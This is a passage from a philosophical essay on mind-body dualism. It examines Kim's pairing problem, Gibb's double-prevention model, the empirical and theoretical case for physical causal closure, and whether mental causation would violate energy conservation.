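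Unlike the creatures' heads, ours are not empty, as Chalmers acknowledges. Brain damage shows how much of our thinking depends on what is in them. To make the simulation resemble us, the programmers would have to move most of the creatures' thinking into their heads and leave only a remainder in the outside program. The creatures' physiologists would then find working machinery that occasionally did something its parts did not account for, though this would be harder to detect if the remainder were small.

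### Gibb's enabling mind

Some dualists think that a mind could affect the body without leaving any gap to find. Sophie Gibb, who used the case of a button that destroys a barrier and so lets a rock break a vase, applies the same idea to a man called Fred in *The Causal Closure Principle*. Fred has pins and needles and wants to move his hand. He also has a weaker desire to keep still. Gibb describes what happens like this:

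1. Neuron 1 fires in Fred's brain and makes neuron 2 fire.
2. Neuron 2 has the power to make his muscles contract and his hand move.
3. His desire to keep still has the power to stop neuron 2 from doing this.
4. His stronger desire to move blocks the desire to keep still.
5. Neuron 2 makes the hand move.

Philosophers call this double prevention, because one thing prevents another from preventing an event. Both desires are non-physical in Gibb's model. But on theories where a cause must produce its effect, for example by transferring energy to it, the desire to move does not cause the movement. It only stops something else from preventing it. Every cause of the movement is then a physical event, so the model satisfies even strong closure. Gibb calls the desire to move an enabling event and thinks it matters just as much as a cause does, since without it the hand would not have moved.

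The desire to keep still poses a problem. If it could stop neuron 2 from firing, it could change something physical, which Gibb designed the model to avoid. Gibb first considers replying that the desire would not itself hold the body still, because another neuron would do that once neuron 2 was silent. But silencing neuron 2 would already be an effect on the brain. Gibb therefore adds an earlier brain event that causes both the firing of neuron 1 and the desire to move. The desire to move is then already present whenever neuron 2 fires, and the desire to keep still never exercises its power.

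With this addition, closure no longer refutes the model, but the mind's role becomes very small. If both desires were removed and the neurons left unchanged, neurons 1 and 2 would still fire and Fred's hand would move exactly as before. Similarly, if a guard wants to lock a door but a colleague always holds his arm, the door stays open because of the colleague, but it would also stay open if both of them stayed at home.

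Gibb can reply that the desire to keep still does exist, so we should ask what would have happened if only the desire to move had been missing. The addition makes that case hard to imagine, because the brain event that produces the desire to move also starts the neurons firing. Without that brain event, nothing would have made neuron 2 fire, and the hand would have stayed still for purely physical reasons. To give Fred's desire a role, we have to suppose that the brain event occurred but, in this one case, failed to produce the desire.

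Physicalists could also strengthen closure so that it covers enabling events as well as causes. Gibb formulates such a principle but objects that evidence for it would be hard to find, because a scientist who traced the neurons would see an unbroken physical chain whether or not a desire had enabled it. Gibb (2015), in *Defending Dualism*, uses a related point to question the argument that closure must be true because science has found no gaps. Similarly, *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses a case of double prevention to argue that all the truths of physics together would not logically imply that physical causes are complete. That is right, but a physicalist need not claim a logical proof. If an account with only neurons predicts everything that Fred does, that simpler account is better unless there is another reason to include the desires. Physiology cannot supply that reason, because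 on Gibb's model the physical chain would look the same with or without the desires.

### Two guns and two souls

Even if closure is false and souls can affect the physical world, interactionists who believe in separate souls still have to explain why your soul moves your hand and not your neighbour's. This is the pairing problem, the question of what connects a particular non-spatial mind to a particular body. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, thinks this is the best way to state the old objection to souls acting on bodies.

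Kim, who gave the pairing problem its present form, introduces it with an example. Guns A and B fire at the same moment, and two men, Adam and Bob, die at the same moment. Gun A killed Adam and gun B killed Bob. Something must make this true, and Kim calls it a pairing relation. It holds between gun A and Adam and between gun B and Bob, but not between gun A and Bob or gun B and Adam. Here the relation is easy to find, because gun A was the right distance from Adam and pointed at him, and gun B was not.

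We might instead follow the bullet from gun A to Adam. Kim thinks this does not avoid the question, because the chain consists of smaller causes and effects, each of which also needs pairing. His solution, taken from David Hume, is to pair each link with the one next to it in space and time.

Suppose that two souls, A and B, both will a hand to rise at the same moment, and it rises. Kim asks what could make A the cause rather than B. Neither soul has a location, so neither is nearer to the hand or better aimed at it, and no chain of neighbouring events could start from either. *Kim's Pairing Problem and the Viability of Substance Dualism* (Vaught, 2008) reports that Kim also considers psychological relations, such as thinking of the hand or looking at it, and finds that they either need a spatial relation or assume the connection they were meant to explain. Seeing a hand, for example, partly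 consists in being affected by it.

The explanation that soul A moves the hand because the hand belongs to A's body is no better. Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* points out that this explanation is circular if a body is A's only because A is causally connected to it.

Kim makes the two souls alike so that we cannot pair them with bodies by what they want. If one soul willed a hand to rise and the other willed a foot to kick, we could match each act of will to a movement. Real people do have different thoughts, but Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, describes a case in which this would not help. If the universe is big enough, it might contain a perfect duplicate of you, with an identical brain and identical experiences. Your soul should still move only your body, and the contents of your mind cannot explain why, because your duplicate's mind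 has the same contents.

Shiller sets out the argument in three steps:

- If two things differ in what they can affect, they must also differ in some other way, either in themselves or in their relations to the things they affect.
- Two souls that are exactly alike could have power over different bodies.
- Souls have no relations to bodies that could account for the difference.

It follows that souls do not interact with bodies. The opening principle is hard to prove if it covers everything that could exist. Shiller therefore prefers a weaker version, on which a theory becomes less plausible the more unexplained differences in causal power it contains. Interactionism needs at least one such difference for every mind, which makes it implausible but not impossible. This weaker argument is better because it requires dualists to explain only what we would expect any other theory to explain.

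### What could join a soul to a body

John Foster, to whom Kim traces the worry, was a dualist. In *The Immaterial Self* (1991) he proposed that the laws joining minds to brains might apply to particular individuals. One such law might be that whenever this mind wills a hand to rise, this brain starts the movement. Such laws would settle which mind moves which body, even for perfect duplicates. But they would be unlike the laws of physics, which apply to anything with the right properties, as gravity does to anything with mass. There would have to be a separate law for each person, so either new laws come into force whenever a child is born or the universe has always had laws about people who did not yet exist.

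Other dualists say that nothing explains why soul A is paired with body A, since explanations have to stop somewhere. Shiller objects that if nothing ties a soul to a body, nothing stops it from controlling one body today and another tomorrow, yet this never happens. A dualist can answer that each soul is a particular individual, something more than its qualities, and that being that individual ties it to one body for as long as it exists. That would explain why the pairing stays constant but not how it came about, and every soul would need its own unexplained fact. The answer is therefore hardly better than Foster's laws.

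Elisabeth's suggestion that the soul might be extended gives a simpler answer. If your soul is where your brain is, position pairs them just as it pairs guns with victims. Kim asks where exactly the soul would be, what would happen if two souls occupied the same brain, and why a thing in space would not count as material. Shiller considers these hard questions rather than arguments. Dualists believe that minds are different because of experience, and there is no contradiction in something having experiences and a location without being made of matter. On Montero's definition, such a thing would still be non-physical if it were mental at the most basic level.

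If souls were located in space, a law would have to keep each soul with its brain as the person moves. This would not be circular, because the soul's first position would determine which brain it follows. In *Substance Dualism*, Lowe avoids this complication by distinguishing persons, rather than minds, from their bodies. According to *Recent Work on Mental Causation*, Lowe's person is a single thing that thinks and feels but also has a location in space. Giving the mind a location is the most direct reply to Kim's example, but it doesn't help anyone who agrees with Descartes that minds take up no space.

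In *No Pairing Problem* (2011), which Shiller discusses, Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn reject both assumptions that Kim needs: that causes and effects must be spatially related, and that souls cannot be in space. Shiller also credits them with considering a reply based on where souls come from. On this reply, a developing brain produces a soul that can act only on that brain. Two duplicate brains at opposite ends of the universe would therefore each be paired with its own soul. A single general law would cover every case without naming individuals or putting souls in space.

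Shiller doubts that a fact about the past could do this by itself, and thinks it more plausible that the brain gives its soul some lasting feature that fits the two together. Vaught offers a physical example. Two particles prepared together can remain entangled, so that measurements of them give correlated results however far apart they are. Vaught takes this to be causation in which position does not pair cause with effect, and thinks it only "a small conceptual step" from a cause that could be anywhere to a cause that is nowhere. The step is larger than that, since both particles are in the physical world, and physicists disagree about whether measuring one causes anything in the other. But the particles' shared history connects them, so the example lends some support to the idea that a soul's origin could connect it to a brain.

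This seems to be the best reply for those who think souls have no location. It requires them to accept that brains make souls, which rules it out for anyone who, like James, thinks the source of consciousness existed before the brain. Religious dualists have another option. Shiller reports Alvin Plantinga's suggestion that God allows a soul's acts to have only some of their possible effects. That would solve the problem, but it would make God responsible for the result of every decision, as Malebranche thought.

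Chalmers's creatures also have minds with no position in their world. Their programmers can still connect each mind to a body by storing the body's number in the mind's program, where no creature would ever find it. Descartes's union between soul and body would likewise pair each soul with a body if it were a real relation that we cannot observe. Kim objects that the word "united" only names the mystery. Shiller replies that scientists often propose something before they understand it, so not knowing what the union is like does not show that there is none. Still, nobody has explained how such a union works, whereas the programmers know how their link works.

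### Finding the right neurons

Shiller thinks some of these replies might be worth accepting despite their drawbacks if a soul only had to find the right brain, but it also has to find the right neurons.

Suppose you decide to pick up a cup of tea. The brain can work out many of the details, such as how tightly to close the fingers, without any conscious choice, but it still has to receive the goal. That goal can be quite specific, since you could decide to stretch out one finger or spill a little of the tea on purpose. No single cell represents the whole goal. The decision has to set off a pattern across a large number of neurons, scattered among others that it must leave alone, and a different decision a moment later has to set off a different pattern. The cells that control the hand do not differ in any systematic way from those that control the foot, except mainly in which other cells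 they connect to. So a soul cannot recognise the right neurons by what they are like, and the question of what pairs a decision with its neurons arises thousands of times over.

The earlier replies are less able to explain how each decision affects the right brain cells. A soul in space would have to overlap exactly those cells and change shape whenever the person changed their mind, so its shape, rather than the decision, would determine what the body did. If the brain makes the soul, this could explain why that soul is paired with that brain. It is much harder to see how it could also match each possible decision to a scattered group of cells, especially since the cells are even harder to tell apart while the brain is growing. If the pairings have no explanation, there is no reason why deciding to raise an arm does not make the person stamp a foot instead.

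A physicalist can answer that the decision is itself a pattern of activity in the brain, and that nerve fibres connect it to the cells it affects.

Dualists could borrow this answer by proposing a law that gives each experience the same physical effects as the brain state that produces it. A decision would then reach the right neurons because its brain state does, but the effects would again be overdetermined. Alternatively, there could be a law that a decision produces whatever pattern of firing would carry it out. This one law would cover all decisions, and the brain's wiring would determine which neurons fired. Such a law is coherent, but it would pick out a cause by its result, whereas the laws of physics normally work forwards from the present state. There is also no independent evidence for it. An interactionist who rejects closure because nobody has established it should be wary of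 relying on a law with even less support.

### Why the problem also affects one-way models

Kim's example involves souls that act on bodies, but the same problem arises if bodies act on souls. Suppose two people stub their toes at the same moment, and their brains go into exactly the same state. On a receiving-only model with separate souls, each brain produces a pain in one of the souls. If the souls have no location, position cannot determine which soul feels the pain from which toe. In *Arguments against dualism*, Speaks (2006) points out that Kim's problem is about how anything outside space could enter into causal relations, so it threatens not only interactionists but also epiphenomenalists who put minds outside space. Vaught adds that a relation that solved the problem in one direction would presumably solve it in the other.

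The receiving-only model can use the reply about origins, because it already allows brains to act on souls. Pruss could also reply that the basic relation of observing pairs a soul with a brain, and that this explains why the soul makes that brain's body speak and not another. But what makes a soul observe one brain and not another is as hard to explain as what unites a soul with a body.

A projection-only model has fewer ways to answer the pairing problem. If the brain never affects the mind, it cannot produce one either, so the reply about origins is unavailable. Kim's example of two souls willing the same hand to rise already fits this model, since nothing in it depends on what the souls receive. Parallelists do not need a causal link between soul and body, but on their view God still has to decide which soul to match with which body.

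Property dualism escapes the problem as Kim states it, because it treats your pain as a property of your brain, which has a position and connects to your tongue through nerves. The pain doesn't have to be paired with a brain, just as a paperweight's shape doesn't have to be paired with a paperweight. Shiller thinks property dualists who give pain physical effects must still explain why the painfulness affects some neurons and not others. They can say it acts wherever the brain activity that has it takes place. But then the position of that activity explains which neurons respond, and property dualists still have to show that the way the pain feels makes any difference to what those neurons do.

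## How strong is the evidence that the physical world is closed?

Unless the mind works only by removing obstacles, as in Gibb's model, interactionism requires some brain events that earlier physical events do not fully account for. Most physicalists think scientists have good evidence that there are none. The British philosopher David Papineau writes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that if conscious states affected the rest of the world, we could all be "happy interactionists, in the style of Descartes". He thinks the argument from closure stands in the way.

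### Papineau's history

Papineau's article *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001) argues that many philosophers became physicalists in the 1950s and 1960s, and few did earlier, because the evidence for closure had only just become available.

Newton's laws describe how a body moves when forces act on it, but they do not specify which forces exist. For a long time many scientists believed that special forces acted in living things alongside gravity, and a mental force would have been consistent with that view. Others disagreed early on. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* reports that the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, as a student, signed an oath that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act inside an organism. He argued for this partly from the conservation of energy.

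Papineau describes two lines of evidence that eventually settled the matter. He calls one the argument from fundamental forces. Friction, the spring of a bow and the bond between two atoms once looked like separate forces, but physicists traced them to a few basic forces, mostly electrical attraction and repulsion. Papineau infers that any force at work in a brain can be traced to basic forces too.

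This is a reasonable induction, but the list of basic forces has grown as well as shrunk. Physicists added the strong and weak nuclear forces in the twentieth century, after they began to study the insides of atoms, so a dualist might expect the study of brains to reveal another force. The physicalist can reply that nuclear forces act only over distances much smaller than an atom. A force that could shift molecules in a brain would have to act on ordinary electrons and protons, and physicists have tested very precisely how those behave. David Lewis thought that if anything non-physical altered the motion of particles, then "physics as we know it is wrong". An interactionist will point out that those tests were not done on particles inside brains.

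The argument from physiology meets this objection better, because it concerns living bodies. If a special force moved matter inside cells, physiologists should have come across movements they could not explain. During the first half of the twentieth century, physiologists and biochemists learned a great deal about how cells work, and none of it pointed to forces that act only there. Papineau thinks that by the 1950s this had persuaded people who had not been convinced by the argument from fundamental forces. The Brains Blog's *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* calls Papineau's article excellent, but adds that its history is necessarily quick and sometimes openly speculative. Philosophers may have had other motives for changing their minds, but their motives do not affect the strength of the evidence.

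*Philosophical Naturalism* (Papineau 1993) defines the physical in terms of whatever categories scientists eventually need to explain the behaviour of matter. These categories might include something mental, as might the finished physics in Hempel's problem. Papineau's argument therefore also needs the claim that they will not, and only evidence from physiology can support that claim.

### What physiologists have measured

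The best early evidence about nerve cells came from a squid nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across its membrane steady, measured the sodium and potassium currents, and wrote equations to fit them. In 1952 they used these equations, which describe only charged atoms crossing a membrane, to calculate how fast an impulse would travel along the fibre when the voltage was free to change. They got 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured 21.2.

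Since the 1970s physiologists have also recorded the current through single channels, the pores that let charged atoms through. A channel opens and closes at irregular moments, and the equations give only the odds. Signalling at synapses, where one cell releases a chemical that acts on another, is also a matter of odds. At many synapses in the cortex an arriving impulse often releases nothing. Physiologists have established only probabilities at this scale, which leaves more room for a mind to act than the findings on the squid fibre do.

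Suppose an impulse releases the chemical 30 percent of the time, and a decision raises this to 31 percent. To have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need to record about 33,000 impulses with the decision and as many without it, keeping everything else the same. Nobody has done this for a person's decisions.

Effects this small are enough for some dualists. Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, describes a view on which experiences cause slight departures from physical law in the firing of neurons, and ordinary physical processes then amplify these into movements. He accepts that the evidence rules out cruder views, such as the view that experiences make a body immune to gravity. But he says that nobody can yet check the special predictions of the view he describes, and that he is "unimpressed" by the empirical case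 for closure.

A physicalist can object that the mind's influence must be big enough to settle what someone does and small enough to have escaped notice. A decision to lift a cup has to influence many cells together. If it shifted 10,000 synapses by one percentage point each, an experimenter who could record all of them would need only a handful of trials to detect the effect. A smaller influence could be enough if the brain were so finely balanced that one synapse could tip it, but a dualist would have to show that brains are balanced in this way whenever people make decisions.

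Experimenters cannot yet record 10,000 chosen synapses at once in an awake animal. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. They had recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then traced about half a billion connections in the same tissue. But the recordings track changes in calcium, which are slower than the neurons' impulses, and the wiring does not show how strongly each synapse was working at a given moment. Nobody can yet measure everything that reaches a neuron in an awake brain and check whether the neuron fires exactly as often as physics predicts.

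Chance by itself is no argument for a mind, but Bulle (2025), in *The Causal Closure of the Physical Challenged in the Light of Causality*, argues that it counts against closure. Her example is genetic mutation, where the effect of a change in DNA on how an organism works does not follow necessarily from what was there before. But her example does not count against the probabilistic version of closure, which most physicalists would defend.

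By contrast, engineers do check that computer chips behave as expected. They design a processor so that each state leads to the next one specified, verify this before and after manufacture, and suppress or correct deviations. In *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023), Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argue that if consciousness affects how a system's physical states change over time, AI systems running on these chips are not conscious. Any such effect would be a deviation from the design, so the engineers' process would remove it. Epiphenomenalists can reject the argument because they deny that consciousness has physical effects. Physicalists who think a conscious experience just is a certain kind of computation can reject it too, since on their view the chip's designers would have built the effects of consciousness into the design. The argument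 works best against interactionists who think a machine might acquire a soul.

### From squid to people

Andrew Melnyk, a physicalist quoted in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, argues in two steps that the physical world is closed. Scientists find that the best explanations of many physical effects involve only physical causes, and they can find this without assuming physicalism. We then generalise from those effects to all physical effects.

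Melnyk's generalisation may not hold for cases unlike those in his sample. Most of the effects he sampled happened in things without minds, such as falling weights, chemical reactions and a nerve taken out of a squid, where interactionists never expected a soul to interfere. Evidence against interactionism would have to come from deliberate actions by conscious people, and physiologists know least about the full chain of causes in those cases.

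The physicalist can fairly reply that brains do not look like a new kind of material. The channels and chemicals in a human cortex closely resemble those in other animals, and an embryo grows by steps that look like ordinary chemistry throughout. If the usual rules stop holding at some point, nobody knows where. This makes exceptions less likely but does not rule them out, because dualists already believe that experience first appears at some stage of growth, so they cannot find it incredible that a new effect appears at the same stage.

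### What would make closure true

Justin Tiehen, a physicalist, has a different complaint about the induction. In *Explaining Causal Closure* (2015), he asks what would explain closure if it were true. One possible explanation is that every event is physical, so physical events can have no non-physical causes. Another is that a law of nature shields physical events from anything non-physical, and would do so even if non-physical minds existed.

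He illustrates the difference with baseball. The Kansas City Royals did not win the World Series in 2003. It follows that every event with a cause has a cause other than the 2003 champion Royals, and this lets us construct an argument:

- Every event with a cause has a cause that is not a champion Royal.
- The 2003 champions had effects.
- Those effects did not all have a second, separate cause.
- So the Royals were not the 2003 champions.

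The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but nobody would argue like this. We know the first premise only because we already know who won. The Royals also had no special difficulty causing things. If they had won, they would have caused a great deal, and the premise would have been false.

Tiehen thinks physicalists who hold that every event is physical are in the same position. For them, closure is true because there are no non-physical events, so they should agree that closure would have failed if there had been non-physical minds. But then they cannot use induction to show that closure holds while leaving open whether such minds exist. Tiehen compares this with testing pieces of copper. If you believed that slightly warmer copper would not conduct electricity, finding that all the pieces you tested conduct would give you no reason to think that warmer pieces elsewhere do.

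Tiehen says that accepting both explanations, that everything is physical and that there is also a shield, would commit the physicalist to overdetermination again, since either explanation would be sufficient alone. The physicalist's argument against dualism rules out surplus causes, and Tiehen sees no reason to be more lenient about surplus laws.

In *Grounding Causal Closure*, Tiehen applies the same device to the identity theory, on which each mental property is a physical property. Many philosophers reject this theory because a creature built very differently from us might also feel pain. If they are right, no event has a mental property as the identity theory describes it, so every physical event with a cause has a cause without such a property. This would be another true closure principle, and it would leave pains, as the identity theorist understands them, no causal role. Yet even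 critics of the identity theory think it can easily explain how a pain could cause a groan. Tiehen concludes that it matters what makes a closure principle true, as well as whether it is true.

Tiehen uses the same evidence to argue for physicalism first, and then infers closure from it. If minds were non-physical and had effects, we would expect to find bodily events that physical causes could not explain. We know of no clear case, and he argues that the best explanation is that everything is physical. Papineau holds that if the argument about Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, showed that conscious properties were non-material, we would have to accept epiphenomenalism. Tiehen replies that we would then have lost our reason for believing closure, so we could become interactionists. He regards epiphenomenalism as an excuse for a failed prediction, much like saying that unicorns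 exist but leave no hoofprints.

This seems to go too far, because the failure to find unexplained events would still count for something. Suppose Mary's case convinces a philosopher that experiences are non-physical. Before looking at any physiology, the philosopher thinks it nine times as likely that experiences have physical effects as that they have none. If she thinks there was a one in five chance that physiologists would have missed such effects until now, the lack of findings reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to 1.8 to 1, and she should still lean towards interactionism. If she thinks the chance was one in fifty, the odds become more than five to one in favour of epiphenomenalism. The evidence therefore still counts after a successful argument for dualism, and its weight depends on how likely physiologists were to notice the effects. They were very likely to notice large and frequent effects,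 but had almost no chance of noticing a shift of one percentage point at a few synapses.

### Whether physics mentions causes

Closure is a claim about causes, and some philosophers doubt that fundamental physics contains any. Tiehen uses this doubt against Melnyk in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic equations of motion work equally well in both directions of time. Causes are also particular events, while the equations relate the state of one whole region to the state of another. He says those equations give no more reason to count Lee Harvey Oswald's shot as a cause of Kennedy's death than the publication of a philosophy article in 1951. If that is right, fundamental physics supplies no examples of physical causes to generalise from, and the induction has to rely on sciences such as thermodynamics and chemistry.

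Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, take this further. Like Levin, they borrow Judea Pearl's account of causation, and they stress its direction: manipulating a cause changes its effect, but not the other way round. For example, heating a room changes the thermometer's reading, but changing the reading does not heat the room. Newton's equation *f = ma* has no such direction, and we can rearrange it freely. To express that we change acceleration by changing force, we have to add a direction, which they write as *a := f/m*. They argue that closure therefore has no definition in the language of physics. Physics requires only that physical states determine later physical states.

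Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue that closure can be defined in causal terms, and that it may be false when defined that way. Their model has two layers. The lower layer contains physical states, and the upper layer sets equations that those states must satisfy. A feedback mechanism measures how far the lower layer is from satisfying the equations and corrects it. Changing the equations changes the lower layer, so the upper layer is a cause. A thermostat is roughly similar, since turning the dial warms the room but warming the room does not turn the dial. When Ohmura and Kuniyoshi translate the model back into physics, they replace :=, which marks the direction of causation, with an ordinary equals sign. One physical state then simply follows from another, and no outside force appears.

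In an earlier paper, *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) rejected the assumption that laws about neurons are enough to explain what neurons do, and called for additional psychological laws about the whole system. This version of the point has more consequences for a working neuroscientist, who would expect to make wrong predictions by looking only at how one neuron affects the next.

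Neither paper is likely to help dualists. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are materialists, and everything in their upper layer is physical in the physicist's sense. They show that someone can call mental events causes without contradicting physics. Physicalists can also state closure without the word "cause". Montero and Papineau did so in 2005, when they wrote that preceding physical conditions and laws determine every physical event, insofar as anything determines it. If a soul made a neuron fire that would not otherwise have fired, this principle would be false, however we define causation. Like weak closure, though, it does not rule out physical events having other causes as well.

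### Effects that no experiment could find

Saad builds a dualist theory in this remaining space. He distinguishes closure from what he calls observational closure, the claim that closure has no observable violations. A violation is observable if an experiment permitted by the laws of nature would reveal it. Observational closure is weaker than closure because it allows violations that no possible experiment could detect. Saad adopts it as a working hypothesis to see what dualists should say if the evidence from physics and neuroscience turned out to be perfect.

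Saad's theory, delegatory dualism, depends on the difference between guaranteeing an event and causing it. Suppose that a major and a sergeant both order some troops to advance. The troops would have obeyed the sergeant, but because the major outranks him, they advance on the major's order. When someone stubs a toe, the brain goes into a state that would by itself make the person say "that hurts". Saad proposes a law that whenever a physical state has the powers that belong to a certain experience, that experience occurs too. Under a further law, the pain causes the words in place of the brain state. The brain state still guarantees the words, because the laws ensure that they follow.

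Closure is false on this theory, since the words have no sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain. But the person says exactly what a physicalist would predict. The words are not overdetermined either, because only the pain causes them.

Saad considers the worry that this is a conspiracy, because conscious and unconscious systems would appear to obey the same physical law for quite different reasons, as if someone had adjusted the laws to hide the difference. He answers that the purpose of the law linking experiences to matching brain states is to determine which brain states bring which experiences, and that hiding the difference is a side effect. He also admits that his theory makes the same testable predictions as epiphenomenalism and physicalism, but argues that this is no reason to reject only his.

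The drawback is that the pain makes very little difference. Without it, the brain state would have produced the same words, just as the troops would have advanced on the sergeant's order. On the account of causation that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi use, the pain is hard to see as a cause, because removing it changes nothing. Saad's theory works only if causing something involves more than making a difference to whether it happens. Many dualists do think of causation in that way, and the theory offers them a coherent way to accept all the evidence, but it gives nobody a new reason to believe that pains have effects.

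### Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem

If theories can agree about every physical event, we may be unable to tell them apart by experiment. In *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, Kleiner and Hartmann (2021) give a proof based on this idea and conclude that closure is unscientific.

They define closure for a theory of consciousness using two sets of physical events. *N* contains the events that present or future natural science explains, predicts or determines, and *E* contains the events that the theory includes. The theory obeys closure if every event in *E* matches an event in *N*, so that it changes nothing in natural science's account of the physical world.

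Next they consider data, which physical events determine. A hard disk stores data as a pattern of magnetised regions, so two copies of the disk cannot hold different data unless some of the regions differ. The same is true of ink on paper, the signal from a button and the sound of someone saying "I saw it". There is therefore a function *d* that takes a set of physical events and gives the data that could result from an experiment. Adding events to the set does not change the output of *d*, provided the set already includes the events that make up the storage device.

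The proof takes two theories that both obey closure, with sets of events *E₁* and *E₂*:

1. Both theories accept that the experiment takes place, so both sets include the events that make up the storage device.
2. Everything in *E₁* is also in *N*, so the two sets give the same data: *d(E₁) = d(N)*.
3. For the same reason, *d(E₂) = d(N)*.
4. Therefore *d(E₁) = d(E₂)*, and the two theories allow exactly the same results.

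The proof holds for any experiment, so no experiment can tell the theories apart. Kleiner and Hartmann apply this result to nearly all the leading scientific theories of consciousness. Introspection does not help, because a scientist can share what she notices in herself only by saying it or writing it down.

The proof is valid, but a physicalist should question how it defines closure. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness on 256 people who looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brains. The theories made different predictions about physical events in the brain. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back of the cortex should have stayed synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. According to global workspace theory, there should have been a burst of activity at the front when the picture disappeared. The researchers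 did not find the lasting synchrony, and mostly did not find the burst.

Under Kleiner and Hartmann's definition, a theory that makes a false prediction about the brain does not obey closure, because it includes an event that is not in *N*. But someone who wrongly predicts a burst of activity has made a mistake about neurons without denying that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. So causal closure, as physicalists understand it, does not imply the condition that the proof needs. Kleiner and Hartmann allow that a theory may be wrong about physical events and that experiments may show this. But they insist that if theories share one underlying account of the physical world, experiments must give the same results whichever theory is true. This is correct for theories that agree about the brain in every detail, but few actual rival theories do.

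Some disagreements would remain even then. A patient might say that she saw nothing, although the back of her brain responded to a picture. If two theorists agree about every neuron and every word but disagree about whether she had an experience she could not report, no recording will decide between them. An identity theorist would choose the simpler theory, as chemists did when they decided that water is H₂O and not something that always accompanies H₂O. Kleiner and Hartmann reply to a similar comparison, with temperature, that rival theories of temperature would disagree about how particles behave, so experiments could decide between them. The comparison therefore holds only if a theory of consciousness also has consequences for neurons. A physicalist who defines experiences by what they do will say that it does.

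It also doesn't follow that closure is unscientific. The theorem concerns two theories that both accept closure. An experiment could still distinguish either of them from a theory that rejects it, for example by finding neurons that fire more often during a decision than their inputs can explain. Kleiner and Hartmann want theorists to abandon closure and state how consciousness influences reports. This would make the theories easier to test, but that is no evidence that consciousness does influence reports.

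## Would a mind acting on the brain break energy conservation?

Many physicalists argue that a non-physical mind would have to create energy to move matter in the brain, which energy conservation rules out. They therefore think there is no need to look inside brains for signs of such a mind.

### From Leibniz to Dennett

Descartes believed that the total quantity of motion never changes, and he measured it by multiplying each body's size by its speed, ignoring direction. Suppose a particle in the brain is moving east and a soul turns it north at the same speed. By Descartes's measure, the quantity of motion stays the same, and some of his followers thought souls could steer bodies in this way without disturbing the physical world. By the end of the seventeenth century, however, physicists knew that the quantity that stays constant is momentum, which is mass times velocity and has a direction.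 The turned particle has lost its eastward momentum and gained northward momentum that nothing physical gave it. Leibniz, who had also proposed an early version of energy conservation, concluded that a soul could not act on a body "without a complete derangement of the laws of Nature". He still believed in souls, but thought the conservation laws pointed to pre-established harmony.

Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, describes how later critics used this argument. After James Joule and others put energy conservation on a firm experimental footing in the nineteenth century, philosophers used it to argue that there are no souls at all. Daniel Dennett calls the conflict with physics the "inescapable and fatal flaw" of dualism. Paul Churchland argues that anything non-physical acting in the brain would violate the conservation of both energy and momentum. Mario Bunge predicted that if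 minds could create energy, physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse.

Bunge also thought that energy would disappear whenever matter acted on a mind, but it is unclear why a nonphysical thing would have to absorb energy to be affected. If it wouldn't, the objection applies only to causation from mind to brain, and a model in which the mind only receives from the brain violates no conservation law.

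Newton and Leonhard Euler, the leading physicists of their generations, both believed that minds move bodies. In a draft of his *Opticks*, Newton wrote of the power of life and will by which animals move themselves "with great and lasting force". His third law requires a body to push back on whatever pushes it, and nobody knows what it would mean for a brain to push back on a soul. He should therefore have expected momentum conservation to fail. Euler, who first wrote the equations for conservation at each point of a fluid, attacked Leibniz's pre-established harmony in his letters to a German princess. Pitts infers that Leibniz's argument troubled neither man, although neither seems to have answered it directly. Their example carries less weight for energy than for momentum, because both thought that the forerunner of energy was lost whenever soft bodies collided, and Joule's experiments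 came long after their deaths.

### Conservation in every region

In physics, the law of energy conservation applies to each region of space separately. This is more demanding than the version taught in school, which says only that the total energy of the universe is constant. As Collins states the law in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism*, the energy in a region changes at exactly the rate at which energy flows in or out through its boundary. If a heating element supplies an oven with 1,000 joules a second and 300 leak out through the walls, the energy inside rises by 700 joules a second. The brain's energy goes up and down as blood brings in fuel and carries away heat, but the law requires every change to match a flow across the brain's surface.

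For a region small enough to count as a point, the law is known as the continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = 0

Here ρ is the energy per unit of volume, and ∂ρ/∂t is how fast it is growing. **J** is the flow of energy, and ∇·**J** is how much more flows out of the point than into it. If more flows in than out, ∇·**J** is negative and ρ grows by the same amount. If something creates energy on the spot, the equation needs a source term, *s*, for the energy created in each unit of volume each second:

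∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = *s*

If a soul added 5 joules a second to the oven, the energy inside would rise by 705 joules a second although only 700 came through the walls. *s* would be positive somewhere inside the oven and zero in the rest of the kitchen. Pitts (2019) points out in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* that conservation can fail slightly in one place and hold perfectly everywhere else. This answers Bunge, since refrigerators would still work even if souls acted on brains.

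### Why the law holds where it does

In 1918 the German mathematician Emmy Noether proved that if the laws governing a system stay the same over time, its energy is conserved, and if they are the same from place to place, its momentum is conserved. She also proved the converse, so if the laws vary in either way, the corresponding quantity is not conserved. Both results hold for theories in which a single rule, the principle of least action, determines how a system changes. Nearly all of fundamental physics is built on such theories.

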